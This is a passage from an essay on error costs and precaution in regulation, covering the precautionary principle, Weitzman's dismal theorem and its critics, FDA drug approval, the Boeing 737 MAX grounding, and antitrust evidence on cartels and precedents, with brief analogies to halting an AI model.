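Intervening can also be hard to reverse. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, notes that greenhouse gases leave the atmosphere very slowly, so emissions do partly irreversible damage. But insulating houses and redesigning cars to cut emissions takes money that can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be small. The lasting damage is a reason to act early, and the unrecoverable spending is a reason to wait. The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, makes the same point about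 equipment built for a single use. The standard example is a fishing fleet.

A ban can also destroy know-how, because lifting it does not reassemble a team of engineers that has broken up. Suppose that in the example a postponed project costs 3 to restart. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × (10 − 3) = 5.6, which is less than the 6 from starting now. Starting now is the better choice at any restart cost above 2.5. Option value therefore favors whichever choice leaves more room for correction, so the two have to be compared. A temporary pause that keeps the team on the payroll may preserve the option cheaply, but a pause that lasts until the firm closes eliminates it.

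### Precaution as a legal principle

Lawyers and diplomats addressed the same worry with the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. The idea took shape in West Germany in the 1970s, in response to acid rain and the pollution of the North Sea. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than twenty definitions and sorts the main ones by strictness.

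The weak form appears in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full certainty is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". This is compatible with error-cost analysis. An authority that acts at a 10% probability of harm because the harm would be ten times as costly as the precaution satisfies both Principle 15 and the threshold formula.

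The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed at a conference in Racine, Wisconsin, in 1998. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. It does not mention cost, and it puts the burden of proof on the people proposing an activity rather than on the public. Kaivanto finds the text ambiguous about whether cost could ever excuse a failure to take precautions, but he thinks the signatories meant that it could not.

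A still stronger version, which Kaivanto takes from a 2002 text by Blackwelder, would block a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. That is more certainty than criminal courts require to convict. In the formula, this version sets the decision threshold at zero, which is right only if wrongful intervention causes no loss or wrongful inaction causes infinite loss.

### Sunstein's narrower principles

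Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at Chicago, made the best-known case against the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that the principle gives no guidance because there are risks on every side, so anyone who applied it consistently would have to forbid both an activity and the ban on it. Restricting nuclear power avoids accidents, but if coal replaces it, people breathe dirtier air. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment.

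He then asked why so many people still think the principle tells them what to do, and he offered a psychological explanation. People notice risks that come easily to mind and feel losses more than missed gains. They also tend to trust nature more than technology, and when an outcome frightens them they pay little attention to how likely it is. So they apply the principle to one risk and overlook the others.

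This criticism is much less damaging to the weak form, which Sunstein regarded as sensible but nearly a truism. It is also weaker when the risks on one side are much larger than those on the other. A rule that applied only to disasters would not contradict itself if the activity could cause a disaster and the ban could not.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed two principles for irreversible and catastrophic harms. The first builds on Arrow and Fisher's work and holds that when regulators do not know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, it can be worth paying something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. Because any death or loss of time is irreversible in some sense, Sunstein required that the harm also be serious. The cost of keeping the option must also be reasonable.

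The second principle covers catastrophic harm and calls for special attention to the worst case even when it is very unlikely. Sunstein argued that people often fail to appreciate how large an expected loss a rare catastrophe represents, that politicians delay when the costs of prevention fall today and the benefits arrive long after they have left office, and that sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. In that last case he was willing to consider the maximin rule, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only where the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it does not require an enormous sacrifice. Both principles change how much weight a remote possibility receives, but a regulator still has to weigh costs on both sides.

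### Posner puts a price on extinction

Posner, by then a federal judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to the same problem in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He defined a catastrophe as a very unlikely event whose harm would be so great and sudden that it would seem disconnected from the events before it. His examples included asteroid strikes, bioterrorism, abrupt global warming and a particle accelerator accident.

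Posner applied his method to a particle accelerator on Long Island. A few physicists had considered whether its collisions might create a strangelet, an exotic form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. They thought this extremely unlikely. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered conservative, and supposed an annual probability of 1 in 10 million. The expected cost is then $60 million a year, enough to matter when deciding whether the experiment is worth running. Both inputs are guesses, so the calculation is useful mainly for showing that one cannot dismiss a risk just because it is improbable.

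Posner knew that the probabilities were often unavailable, and he suggested two ways to work without them. The first was to calculate the probability implied by current spending. If a government spends no more than $4 million a year to eliminate a risk of a $600 trillion loss, it is behaving as though the annual probability were about 1 in 150 million. Scientists who cannot supply an exact figure may still be able to say that this one is far too low. The second was to find a range of spending within which the benefits clearly exceed the costs, and to stay inside it without seeking the exact optimum. Both methods help most when current spending is badly wrong. They cannot settle a case where informed people disagree about the probability by a factor of a thousand.

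### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave a mathematical reason to doubt that such calculations converge, which he called the dismal theorem. The theorem depends on the tail of a probability distribution, the part that describes extreme outcomes. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls at least exponentially in a thin-tailed distribution and more slowly in a fat-tailed one. Pindyck compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution for global warming by the end of the century, setting both so that the chance of at least 4.5°C is about 10%.

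| Warming of at least | Thin tail (exponential) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

The two forecasts look the same in the first row, but at 20°C the fat-tailed probability is almost 400 times the other.

Weitzman then showed why fat tails should be common where experience is limited. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, but people must estimate its spread from past observations. The true spread may be much larger than the estimate, and averaging over the possible spreads gives a different distribution, Student's t, which has a fat tail. Under the bell curve, the chance of landing more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. Under a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which corresponds to ten observations, the chance of a comparable result is about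 1 in 2,700. More data narrow this gap but don't close it, because extreme events hardly ever appear in the record.

The last step is to value what people lose. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to the poor than to the rich. In a standard formula, called constant relative risk aversion, its value is 1/C^η, where C is consumption and η measures risk aversion. With η at 2, halving consumption makes the next unit four times as valuable. As consumption approaches zero, that value grows without limit.

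Pindyck's simplified version assumes that warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, so the value of an extra unit of consumption becomes (1 + T)². Under the thin-tailed distribution, the expected value of that unit is 13. Under the fat-tailed one, counting warming only up to 10°C gives about 8, up to 100°C about 41, and up to 1,000°C about 198, and the total keeps growing without limit. A policy that reduced warming even slightly would then have an unlimited expected benefit, and society ought to give up almost all its income to pay for it.

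Weitzman did not recommend that. He set a minimum level of consumption, corresponding to the collapse of civilisation, and tied it to a figure like the one economists use for the value of a human life. Under his theorem, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption then grows without limit as that figure rises. He calculated that with risk aversion of 2 and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life, society should pay about 83% of its consumption to remove the risk if survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption. If survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption, roughly what studies suggest for an individual life, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody knows which figure to use for a civilisation, and the answer depends heavily on it.

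The argument needs several assumptions:

- Nothing known in advance puts a firm limit on the damage. Weitzman excluded cases where a disaster can destroy only a small part of what people have.
- The value of extra consumption keeps rising steeply as consumption falls towards zero.
- People learn about the spread of outcomes from a finite amount of data, and their starting beliefs do not rule out very large spreads.
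- There are only two periods, roughly two centuries apart, so nobody can learn along the way and change course.

Weitzman called the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" but wanted analysts to decide case by case whether it applied, an approach he named with the antitrust term "rule of reason". He thought the theorem applied weakly to genetically modified crops, because evolution has already tried countless mutations and kept few of them. He was also less worried about asteroids, because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have struck. He was more worried about climate change, because nobody had ever put so much greenhouse gas into the atmosphere so quickly. He used 22 published studies to estimate a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance above 20°C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude".

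### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

William Nordhaus's models of climate and the economy had favoured tightening emission limits gradually. He replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009), accepting that the choice of distribution matters but arguing that the theorem's conditions were too limited for it to apply to a wide range of uncertain situations.

Nordhaus developed this argument in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. A fat tail makes the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite only when risk aversion is at least 1 + k, where k measures how quickly the tail of economic losses thins out. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused most of the largest falls. His estimate of k was about 4.2 for the whole set of disasters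 and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Even the second figure would require risk aversion of about 3.4, well above the value of 2 in Weitzman's examples.

This evidence is relevant, but all of it comes from countries that collapsed while the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid. The sample includes no worldwide collapse, in which there would be no outside help. Weitzman claimed that such data reveal little about events worse than any in the record.

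Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could hardly warm the planet by more than about 12°C. A firm ceiling on warming would remove the infinity. He pointed out, too, that the theorem does not include policies. If no available measure can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes have no bearing on which measure to choose.

Pindyck objected to the other assumption, that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Its value may be very large, he argued, but it is still finite. When he capped that value beyond some catastrophic level of warming, expected benefits became finite even with a fat tail. With a cap, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, since it may put more probability on bad but less extreme outcomes.

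His formulas also show how much the expected value depends on the cap. If the cap applies from 8°C, the expected value is about 12 with the thin tail and 11 with the fat one. If it applies from 20°C, the thin-tailed value rises only to 13, while the fat-tailed value rises to about 21.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) agreed that anyone can remove the infinity by trimming the distribution or changing the formula. His main answer to his critics was that this leaves a large number whose size depends on how they removed the infinity. He wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to try many assumptions about extremes and tell politicians when the results differed.

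Nordhaus and other critics of Weitzman also argued that the world could wait, learn how bad the warming would be, and change course. Weitzman accepted this for pollutants such as ozone and sulphur dioxide, which clear from the air quickly. But he estimated that 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air remains after a century and 20% after a thousand years, and he knew of no technology that could remove it quickly on a large scale.

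I think Weitzman is right that the calculation is fragile and his critics are right that this fragility doesn't prove the tail is fat. Their exchange is still a reason to examine closely how bad the worst case could be before relying on an average.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Nordhaus illustrated his objection to the theorem with an asteroid. Suppose deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under the standard formula for risk aversion, the world should pay however small the probability of impact, even if it had a million zeros after the decimal point. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, observed that real societies tolerate a tiny probability of disaster when preventing it would be ruinously expensive.

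Philosophers know the general problem as Pascal's mugging, a name the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an astonishing reward the next day. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises the reward until even a minute chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet the better bet. The same reasoning applies to threats. If a precaution costs $1 billion and someone alleges a possible loss of a billion billion dollars, the decision threshold falls to a probability of one in a billion. Anyone can allege a bigger loss, so a method that responds only to the size of the alleged loss could justify any precaution.

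One answer, which Pindyck adopted, is to cap the loss assigned to any outcome. This defeats the mugger's argument, but it treats all disasters beyond the cap as equally bad. Another is to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold, such as one in a million. Weitzman called such cut-offs arbitrary, and they could lead a regulator to ignore each of a thousand separate dangers that together amount to a serious one.

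A more careful reply is that the probability should fall as the claim grows. A stranger who promises a thousand times as much is less believable, perhaps by more than a thousand times, and then raising the stakes gains him nothing. This amounts to assuming a thin tail, which is reasonable for muggers, whose promises come with no evidence. It is harder to assume for the situation Weitzman had in mind, a physical process that scientists have measured and whose extremes they cannot rule out. Whether the reply works therefore depends on what supports the alleged probability. A known mechanism, past cases or independent studies could support it, but a bare possibility would not be enough.

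The precaution may also carry its own risk of catastrophe. Weitzman asked how the extreme risks of a warming climate compare with those of the proposed remedies, such as nuclear power, deliberately engineering the climate and storing carbon on the ocean floor, but he had no full answer. If a small chance of catastrophe counts against emitting carbon, an equally well-supported chance of catastrophe has to count against the remedy. An analyst who includes only one of them has settled the result in advance.

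## Drug approval and aircraft grounding: regulators whose errors were counted, 1962 to 2020

Weitzman and his critics argued about a disaster nobody had observed. Drug and aircraft regulators must also decide before they know the outcome, but they decide often, and somebody usually records the results. Economists and investigators have used those records to estimate how common each kind of mistake is and how much harm it does.

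### The drug law of 1962

American drug regulation took its modern form partly because of an antitrust inquiry. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver's Antitrust and Monopoly Subcommittee began hearings at which critics accused drug companies of patenting minor variants of existing drugs and using exaggerated claims to sell them at high prices. At the time a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided within 180 days that the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 removed the deadline, gave the FDA control over clinical trials and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

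Congress might not have passed the stricter law without the thalidomide scandal in Europe, where the drug caused severe birth defects in the babies of women who had taken it. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although some American doctors had received it for experimental use.

Drug statisticians use the antitrust labels the other way round, so the terms here are wrongly approving a drug and wrongly blocking one. Peltzman (1973) tried to measure both in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a chemical formula not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The fall might have had other causes, so Peltzman estimated how many new drugs to expect without the law. He used data for 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to prescriptions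 sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. His equation closely matched the changes in those years, including a fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, some 25 more than companies introduced.

The drop in new drugs did harm only if the missing ones were useful. Peltzman valued new drugs by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. He estimated this at $51.9 million a year for each year's new drugs before the law and $9.9 million after it. Patients go on using a drug for years, so he added up the annual loss of $42 million over later years, discounted at 10%, and got about $420 million.

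That figure would be too high if buyers before 1962 had been paying for drugs that did nothing. Peltzman reasoned that demand for such drugs would have fallen as buyers found out, but the new drugs of 1960 to 1962 had the same 8.3% share of prescriptions in their categories in their fourth year as they had one year after launch. He estimated the final loss at $300 million to $400 million a year from missing drugs, plus about $50 million because established drugs faced less price competition. The net effect resembled a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on prescription drugs each year.

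Peltzman checked this against expert opinion, and one check gives the law some support. The American Medical Association's reviewers expressed doubts about 16 of the 80 drugs they assessed from 1960 to 1962, but only 9 of the 94 from 1964 to 1970, so the doubtful share fell by half. A difference that large had about a 7% chance of arising by luck. Using a pessimistic estimate, Peltzman put the waste on these drugs at around a third of the benefit from new drugs both before and after the law. He concluded that the FDA had reduced the number of bad drugs mainly by reducing the number of all drugs.

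The result depends on two steps that a critic can reasonably doubt. The first is the projection. A line fitted to 15 years of data attributes everything unusual after 1962 to the law, including any caution that companies learned from thalidomide itself. Peltzman responded by comparing the United States with Britain. American companies had introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The second is the assumption that patients and doctors discover within four years whether a drug works. For an illness that usually clears up by itself, a useless drug can look effective indefinitely. In a summary at the time, the libertarian magazine *Reason* predicted that the FDA's defenders would attack this assumption rather than produce a rival calculation. The *Journal of Political Economy*, which had published Peltzman's article, also published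 a comment on it by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975). A 1977 Cato Institute essay describes an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policy specialists for attempts to measure whether the FDA approved too much or too little.

Peltzman warned that his figures showed only orders of magnitude and that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. He covered those drugs in a longer study and found that including them made the law look worse, but the published article leaves out the kind of drug that had prompted Congress to act.

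### Visible and invisible victims

Even if the law did patients that much harm, few of them complained. The economist Alex Tabarrok gives the usual explanation in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay for the libertarian foundation FEE. When the FDA approves a bad drug, newspapers can name some of the people it killed. When it blocks or delays a good one, people die of the disease they already had, and nobody can say which of them the drug would have saved. Tabarrok says those it would have saved lie in an "invisible graveyard". An agency that wants to avoid blame will therefore demand more proof than patients' interests justify.

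The threshold formula shows how large the distortion could be. If wrongly approving a drug and wrongly blocking it do equal harm, the agency should approve any drug that is more likely than not to work. But if officials count only a quarter of the harm from blocking, they will wait until the drug has an 80% chance of working, because 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Posner had made a similar prediction about agencies that do not bear the losses of the innocent people they punish.

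If the argument is right, the FDA should be strict in general, but more lenient where the victims of delay can make themselves visible, for instance by organising, and stricter after a scandal. The prediction about scandals fits 1962. On leniency, the FDA now runs four programmes that speed up drugs for serious conditions, and UCLA Anderson Review describes an agency that accepts a higher risk of failure case by case when patients have few alternatives. This flexibility is hard to reconcile with the idea that the FDA never notices the patients it keeps waiting. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) take a middle position, crediting the FDA with balancing risks and benefits but arguing that strong behavioural biases distort how it does so.

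Officials can also face pressure to approve drugs. The Harvard Gazette's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals* (2008) reported a warning about the agency's more recent time limits. A missed deadline is easy to see, so it can push officials towards approval just as a named victim pushes them away from it. The visible-victims argument is best read as a claim about which errors attract blame, and these can change with the rules.

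### How many useless drugs should pass?

A drug trial can pass a useless drug or fail an effective one, and its designers choose how likely each mistake is. By convention, they allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) instead calculated the error rate for each disease that would do patients the least total harm. Montazerhodjat and Lo had set out the method in a 2015 working paper.

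They imagined a trial that gives the drug to one group and a placebo or the existing treatment to another group of equal size. The drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, with a 50% chance of each. Wrongly approving it does 0.07 of harm per patient, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death, a figure they took from national statistics on the harm done by medical treatment. The harm per patient of wrongly blocking it equals the severity of the disease, which they calculated from the deaths and disability it causes. The trial can also do harm, because participants may receive a harmful drug and each extra person in a group delays a good drug for everyone. They set that delay at 0.004% of the total loss from blocking the drug. They then searched for the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected harm.

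| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Severity accounts for nearly all of the difference. By the threshold formula, a regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug once the chance that it works exceeds 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or 9%. For a prostate cancer drug, the threshold is 58%. The number of patients barely affects the best error rate once a disease affects more than 200,000 people. The conventional 2.5% error rate is close to the best rate for HIV/AIDS. But the usual trial design, which pairs that rate with an 85% to 95% chance of detecting a drug that works, would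 be best only for diseases that are both mild (a severity of 0.02 to 0.04) and rare (perhaps 15,000 to 25,000 patients).

About 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed the looser trial recommended in the paper would be useless, compared with under 3% for a conventional trial that detects 90% of good drugs. The paper's argument for accepting this is that patients with no other treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails.

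The model's figure for the loss from blocking a drug is probably too high. It counts the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured it, yet the drug it assumes improves the measured outcome by only an eighth of a standard deviation, a small effect. If an effective drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the loss from wrongly blocking it would be about 0.07, the same as from wrongly approving it, and the threshold would rise from 9% to about 50%. The single figure of 0.07 for side effects is just as rough, since it is the same for a harsh chemotherapy and a mild pill. The result is also sensitive to the assumed chance that the drug works. Raising that chance from 50% to 60% raises the best error rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%.

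The three-author version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* instead gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. These ranges are narrow compared with the uncertainty about how much harm blocking a drug does. The ranking of diseases is more believable than any one percentage, and it is enough to show that a single approval threshold for every disease can't minimise harm.

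### The Boeing 737 MAX

A drug regulator prevents harm by withholding permission, but an aviation regulator that has already certified an aircraft has to withdraw it. A government considering a halt order for an AI model already in use is in much the same position.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. A single faulty sensor could trigger the aircraft's automatic MCAS system, which could push the nose down. On 29 October 2018 a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which blames technical flaws, faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, and poor oversight by the FAA.

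The FAA did not ground the aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, it issued a directive to airlines on 7 November, and about a month after the crash it estimated the remaining risk. It projected at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 if Boeing never fixed the fault (Roll Call, *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 MAX crash*, 2019). The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react within 10 seconds (AIN, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019). Steve Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, defended the decision at a congressional hearing, explaining that the agency had thought the directive would be enough, according to Aerospace America.

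On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. This crash and the earlier MAX crash together killed 346 people, and a rescue diver died while recovering bodies from the earlier one. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion, including compensation to airlines. The estimate leaves out airlines' uncompensated losses, and some of Boeing's lost sales went to a competitor and so were not a loss to society.

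The estimate of 15 crashes covers decades of flying by thousands of planes, so it is a weaker reason to ground the aircraft than it first appears. If each plane makes 50,000 flights in its life, 15 crashes amount to one in every 16 million flights. That agrees fairly well with The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, which translates the estimate into a crash every two or three years. The MAX's actual record by the time of the grounding was far worse, at about two catastrophic accidents per million flights, according to unofficial industry data in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*.

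To apply the decision threshold, suppose that in December 2018 the fleet would have made another 300,000 flights before Boeing could deliver a fix. At $10 million per death, close to the figure American transport officials use, a crash would cost about $2 billion. A second crash would also lead to the long grounding, bringing the total to about $20.6 billion. An early grounding costs money whether or not a crash was coming, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of a crash multiplied by that total.

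| Crash rate assumed | Chance of a crash before the fix | Most that an early grounding should cost |
|---|---|---|
| FAA estimate, 1 in 16 million flights | 1.9% | $0.4 billion |
| Record by March 2019, 1 in 500,000 flights | 45% | $9.3 billion |

If a five-month grounding cost $5 billion, in proportion to Boeing's later losses, the threshold for grounding would be about 24%. The FAA's estimate was far below that, so its decision was defensible on that estimate. The later record suggests that the true rate was far above the threshold, which would make the decision badly wrong.

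Three inputs are especially uncertain. The first is the crash rate, because a single crash is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a fortieth of the observed one to more than five times it. The second is how long an early grounding would have lasted. If it had lasted as long as the real one and cost $18.6 billion, the threshold would have been about 90%, and grounding would rarely have been justified on these terms. The third is what a crash costs beyond the lives lost. If only the $2 billion for those lives is counted, a $5 billion grounding fails the test even when a crash is certain. Many people would reject the valuation for that reason, since passengers did not agree to bear the risk to save Boeing and the airlines money.

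The FAA could have checked its assumption about pilots before the second crash. If only one crew in 100 loses control when the system misfires, one crash should come with roughly 99 misfires that pilots survived, though airlines would have had to notice them. With only five misfires, the chance of any crash would have been about 5%, so the lack of other incidents should have cast doubt on the assumption that 99% of crews would keep control. If the FAA had assumed that half of all crews would lose control, its estimate would have been 750 crashes, provided crashes rise in proportion. The National Academies of Sciences later reviewed the FAA's method and made 13 recommendations. The Columbian reports that the agency declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the reviewers.

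The MAX case fits the visible-victims argument poorly. The deaths in the first crash were widely reported, so a regulator that cared only about blame should have grounded the aircraft immediately. One explanation is that the cost of a grounding was just as visible and fell on one powerful company. The committee's staff accused the FAA of being captured by that company. Another is that officials tend to stick with the default, which means that patients wait for a new drug and passengers keep flying on a certified aircraft. Two agencies are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but if the second is right, a government with only a halt power would probably err towards inaction.

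### When the record runs out

Analysts can estimate these errors because the decisions repeat. Companies bring forward dozens of drugs, airlines make millions of flights, and hospitals and accident investigators record what goes wrong. Even so, Peltzman could not observe the drugs that the law had blocked, and the FAA could not observe the crashes that a grounding would have prevented. Each therefore relied on a model, which later evidence could test.

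No such test is possible for a one-off disaster. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event has not happened in n trials, its probability per trial could still be as high as about 3/n. In the earlier AI example, where a missed danger cost $1 trillion and a needless halt cost $1 billion, the threshold for halting was 0.1%. Developers would have to release about 3,000 models without a catastrophe before they could infer from the record alone that the risk was below that threshold, and the first failure might be the catastrophe itself.

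A safety record must also cover the design being judged. In *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), testimony given two months after the second crash, the FAA cited one passenger death in over 90 million American commercial flights in ten years. Nearly all of those flights were on older designs. The model that preceded the MAX had suffered about one fatal crash in every 10 million flights, but that record did not reflect the risk of a control system that most of the earlier aircraft lacked.

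## Whether markets did correct the monopolies that enforcement missed, 2006 to 2026

Since 2006 economists have gathered a good deal of evidence that can be used to test Easterbrook's assumption that markets correct themselves. It covers how long cartels last and what happens to prices after mergers.

### How long cartels last

Easterbrook wrote in 1984 that cartels "rarely last five years", a claim that Baker calls unsupported. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow tested it in a 2011 study of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. Baker reports that the average cartel in the study lasted more than eight years and the median cartel seven. About 28% lasted at least a decade, and 10% lasted 17 years or more. Antitrust enforcement ended 80% of them, so many would probably have lasted longer without it.

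These figures count only discovered cartels, which could bias the average duration in either direction. Cartels that collapse within months may never attract an investigator, and leaving them out makes the average too long, while leaving out cartels so stable that no member ever confesses makes it too short. Baker cites a 2014 working paper on this problem by Joseph Harrington and Yanhao Wei as generally supporting the use of discovered cartels to estimate how long cartels last.

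A rough calculation shows how much the cartels missing from the sample affect estimates of how long cartels would last without enforcement. Suppose every cartel has the same yearly risk of collapse and the same yearly risk of detection. Detected cartels then last as long on average as undetected ones, and an average life of eight years means that one cartel in eight ends each year. If enforcement causes 80% of those endings, only one cartel in 40 collapses by itself each year, and the average cartel would last 40 years without enforcement. That is surely too long, because the sample leaves out cartels that collapsed unnoticed. If there were three of those for every convicted cartel, enforcement would cause only 20% of the endings, and the average life without it would be 10 years. The average would fall below eight years only if the undiscovered cartels were weaker from the start, which may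 be true, but nobody has observed them.

The evidence undermines Easterbrook's general claim that markets correct monopolies more than it undermines his policy on cartels, since he wanted courts to condemn price fixing outright. It also matters for his policy on other conduct, because a cartel should be among the easiest monopolies for a market to break. Each member can gain by secretly undercutting the rest, whereas a single-firm monopoly has no partners who could undercut it.

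### Baker's list of mistaken assumptions

Baker traces the bias he sees in conservative error-cost arguments partly to five mistaken assumptions about markets.

| Assumption | Baker's answer |
|---|---|
| High prices bring in new firms that restore competition | Dominant firms can block entry, as Microsoft did to browsers and software that threatened Windows |
| A few large firms compete hard, and cartels are unstable | Research links concentration to higher prices, and many cartels have lasted for years |
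| Monopolies innovate more | Firms also innovate to escape competition and to keep up with rivals' research |
| A monopolist can earn only one monopoly profit, so it gains nothing by excluding others | This holds only if it has no rivals, no potential entrants and customers with no alternative |
| Practices common in competitive markets are harmless | A firm with market power can use the same practice to shut out rivals |

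Hylton and Salinger had relied on the last assumption to support their tolerant rule for tying. Baker adds that most studies of such practices come from places where antitrust law already forbids the harmful versions. If researchers find little harm, the practice may be safe, or the law may be deterring firms from misusing it. Researchers cannot tell which without a comparison case where the law does not apply.

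He also finds four mistaken assumptions about institutions: that wrong precedents outlast market power, that complaining competitors manipulate the system, that courts cannot tell harmful exclusion from competition, and that courts cannot control the cost of private lawsuits. Against the second, he argues that large defendants have at least as much influence as their unsuccessful rivals, and that courts have often erred towards tolerance. His example is patent settlements in which brand-name drug makers paid generic manufacturers to drop their patent challenges and stay off the market. Lower courts largely protected these deals until the Supreme Court's *Actavis* decision in 2013. The FTC estimated that the deals cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year.

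The drug settlements are a clear case of a market failing to correct itself. High prices did attract entrants, as Easterbrook predicted. But a monopoly earns more than two competitors do together, so the incumbent could pay the entrant more to stay out than the entrant would have made by competing, and still earn more than it would have with a rival in the market.

In 2005, David Evans and Jorge Padilla offered the opposite kind of evidence, a list of firms that had dominated their markets and then lost that position, including General Motors, IBM, RCA, Kodak, Xerox, U.S. Steel and Harley-Davidson. Baker replies that these firms generally stayed dominant for decades, and Evans and Padilla conceded that the positions were "not ephemeral". The two sides therefore agree about the facts but disagree about how long is too long for dominance to last. The list also includes only firms that lost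 their dominance, so it can't be used to estimate how often dominance ends.

Government also affected how quickly some of them fell. In 1975 Xerox settled an FTC case by agreeing to license its patents to competitors. In 1983 Harley-Davidson obtained a steep temporary tariff on imported heavy motorcycles, which protected it from Japanese firms that were taking its customers. Like Alcoa's decline, these cases do not show what a market does without government intervention.

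### How long wrong precedents last

Baker replies that courts correct mistaken precedents faster than conservatives assume. After seven years, the Supreme Court implicitly overruled *Appalachian Coals*, which had excused a joint selling agency set up by coal producers. After ten, it overruled *Schwinn*, which had condemned manufacturers' limits on where dealers could sell. Lower courts also narrow decisions they dislike, and Congress can change the law. A study Baker cites counted 275 Supreme Court decisions, on statutes of all kinds, that Congress overrode between 1967 and 2011.

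If a wrongly tolerated cartel lasts eight years, a wrong precedent lasts seven to ten, and both do the same damage each year, the decision threshold is between 47% and 56%. This is close to the ordinary civil standard and gives no reason to favour either side.

In *Error Costs in Digital Markets*, a chapter of the 2020 GAI report, Manne defends Easterbrook with a much older precedent. The Supreme Court made resale price maintenance illegal in *Dr. Miles* (1911) and did not overrule that decision until *Leegin* (2007), although most economists had turned against it by the 1960s. If a precedent lasts 96 years, the threshold rises to 92%.

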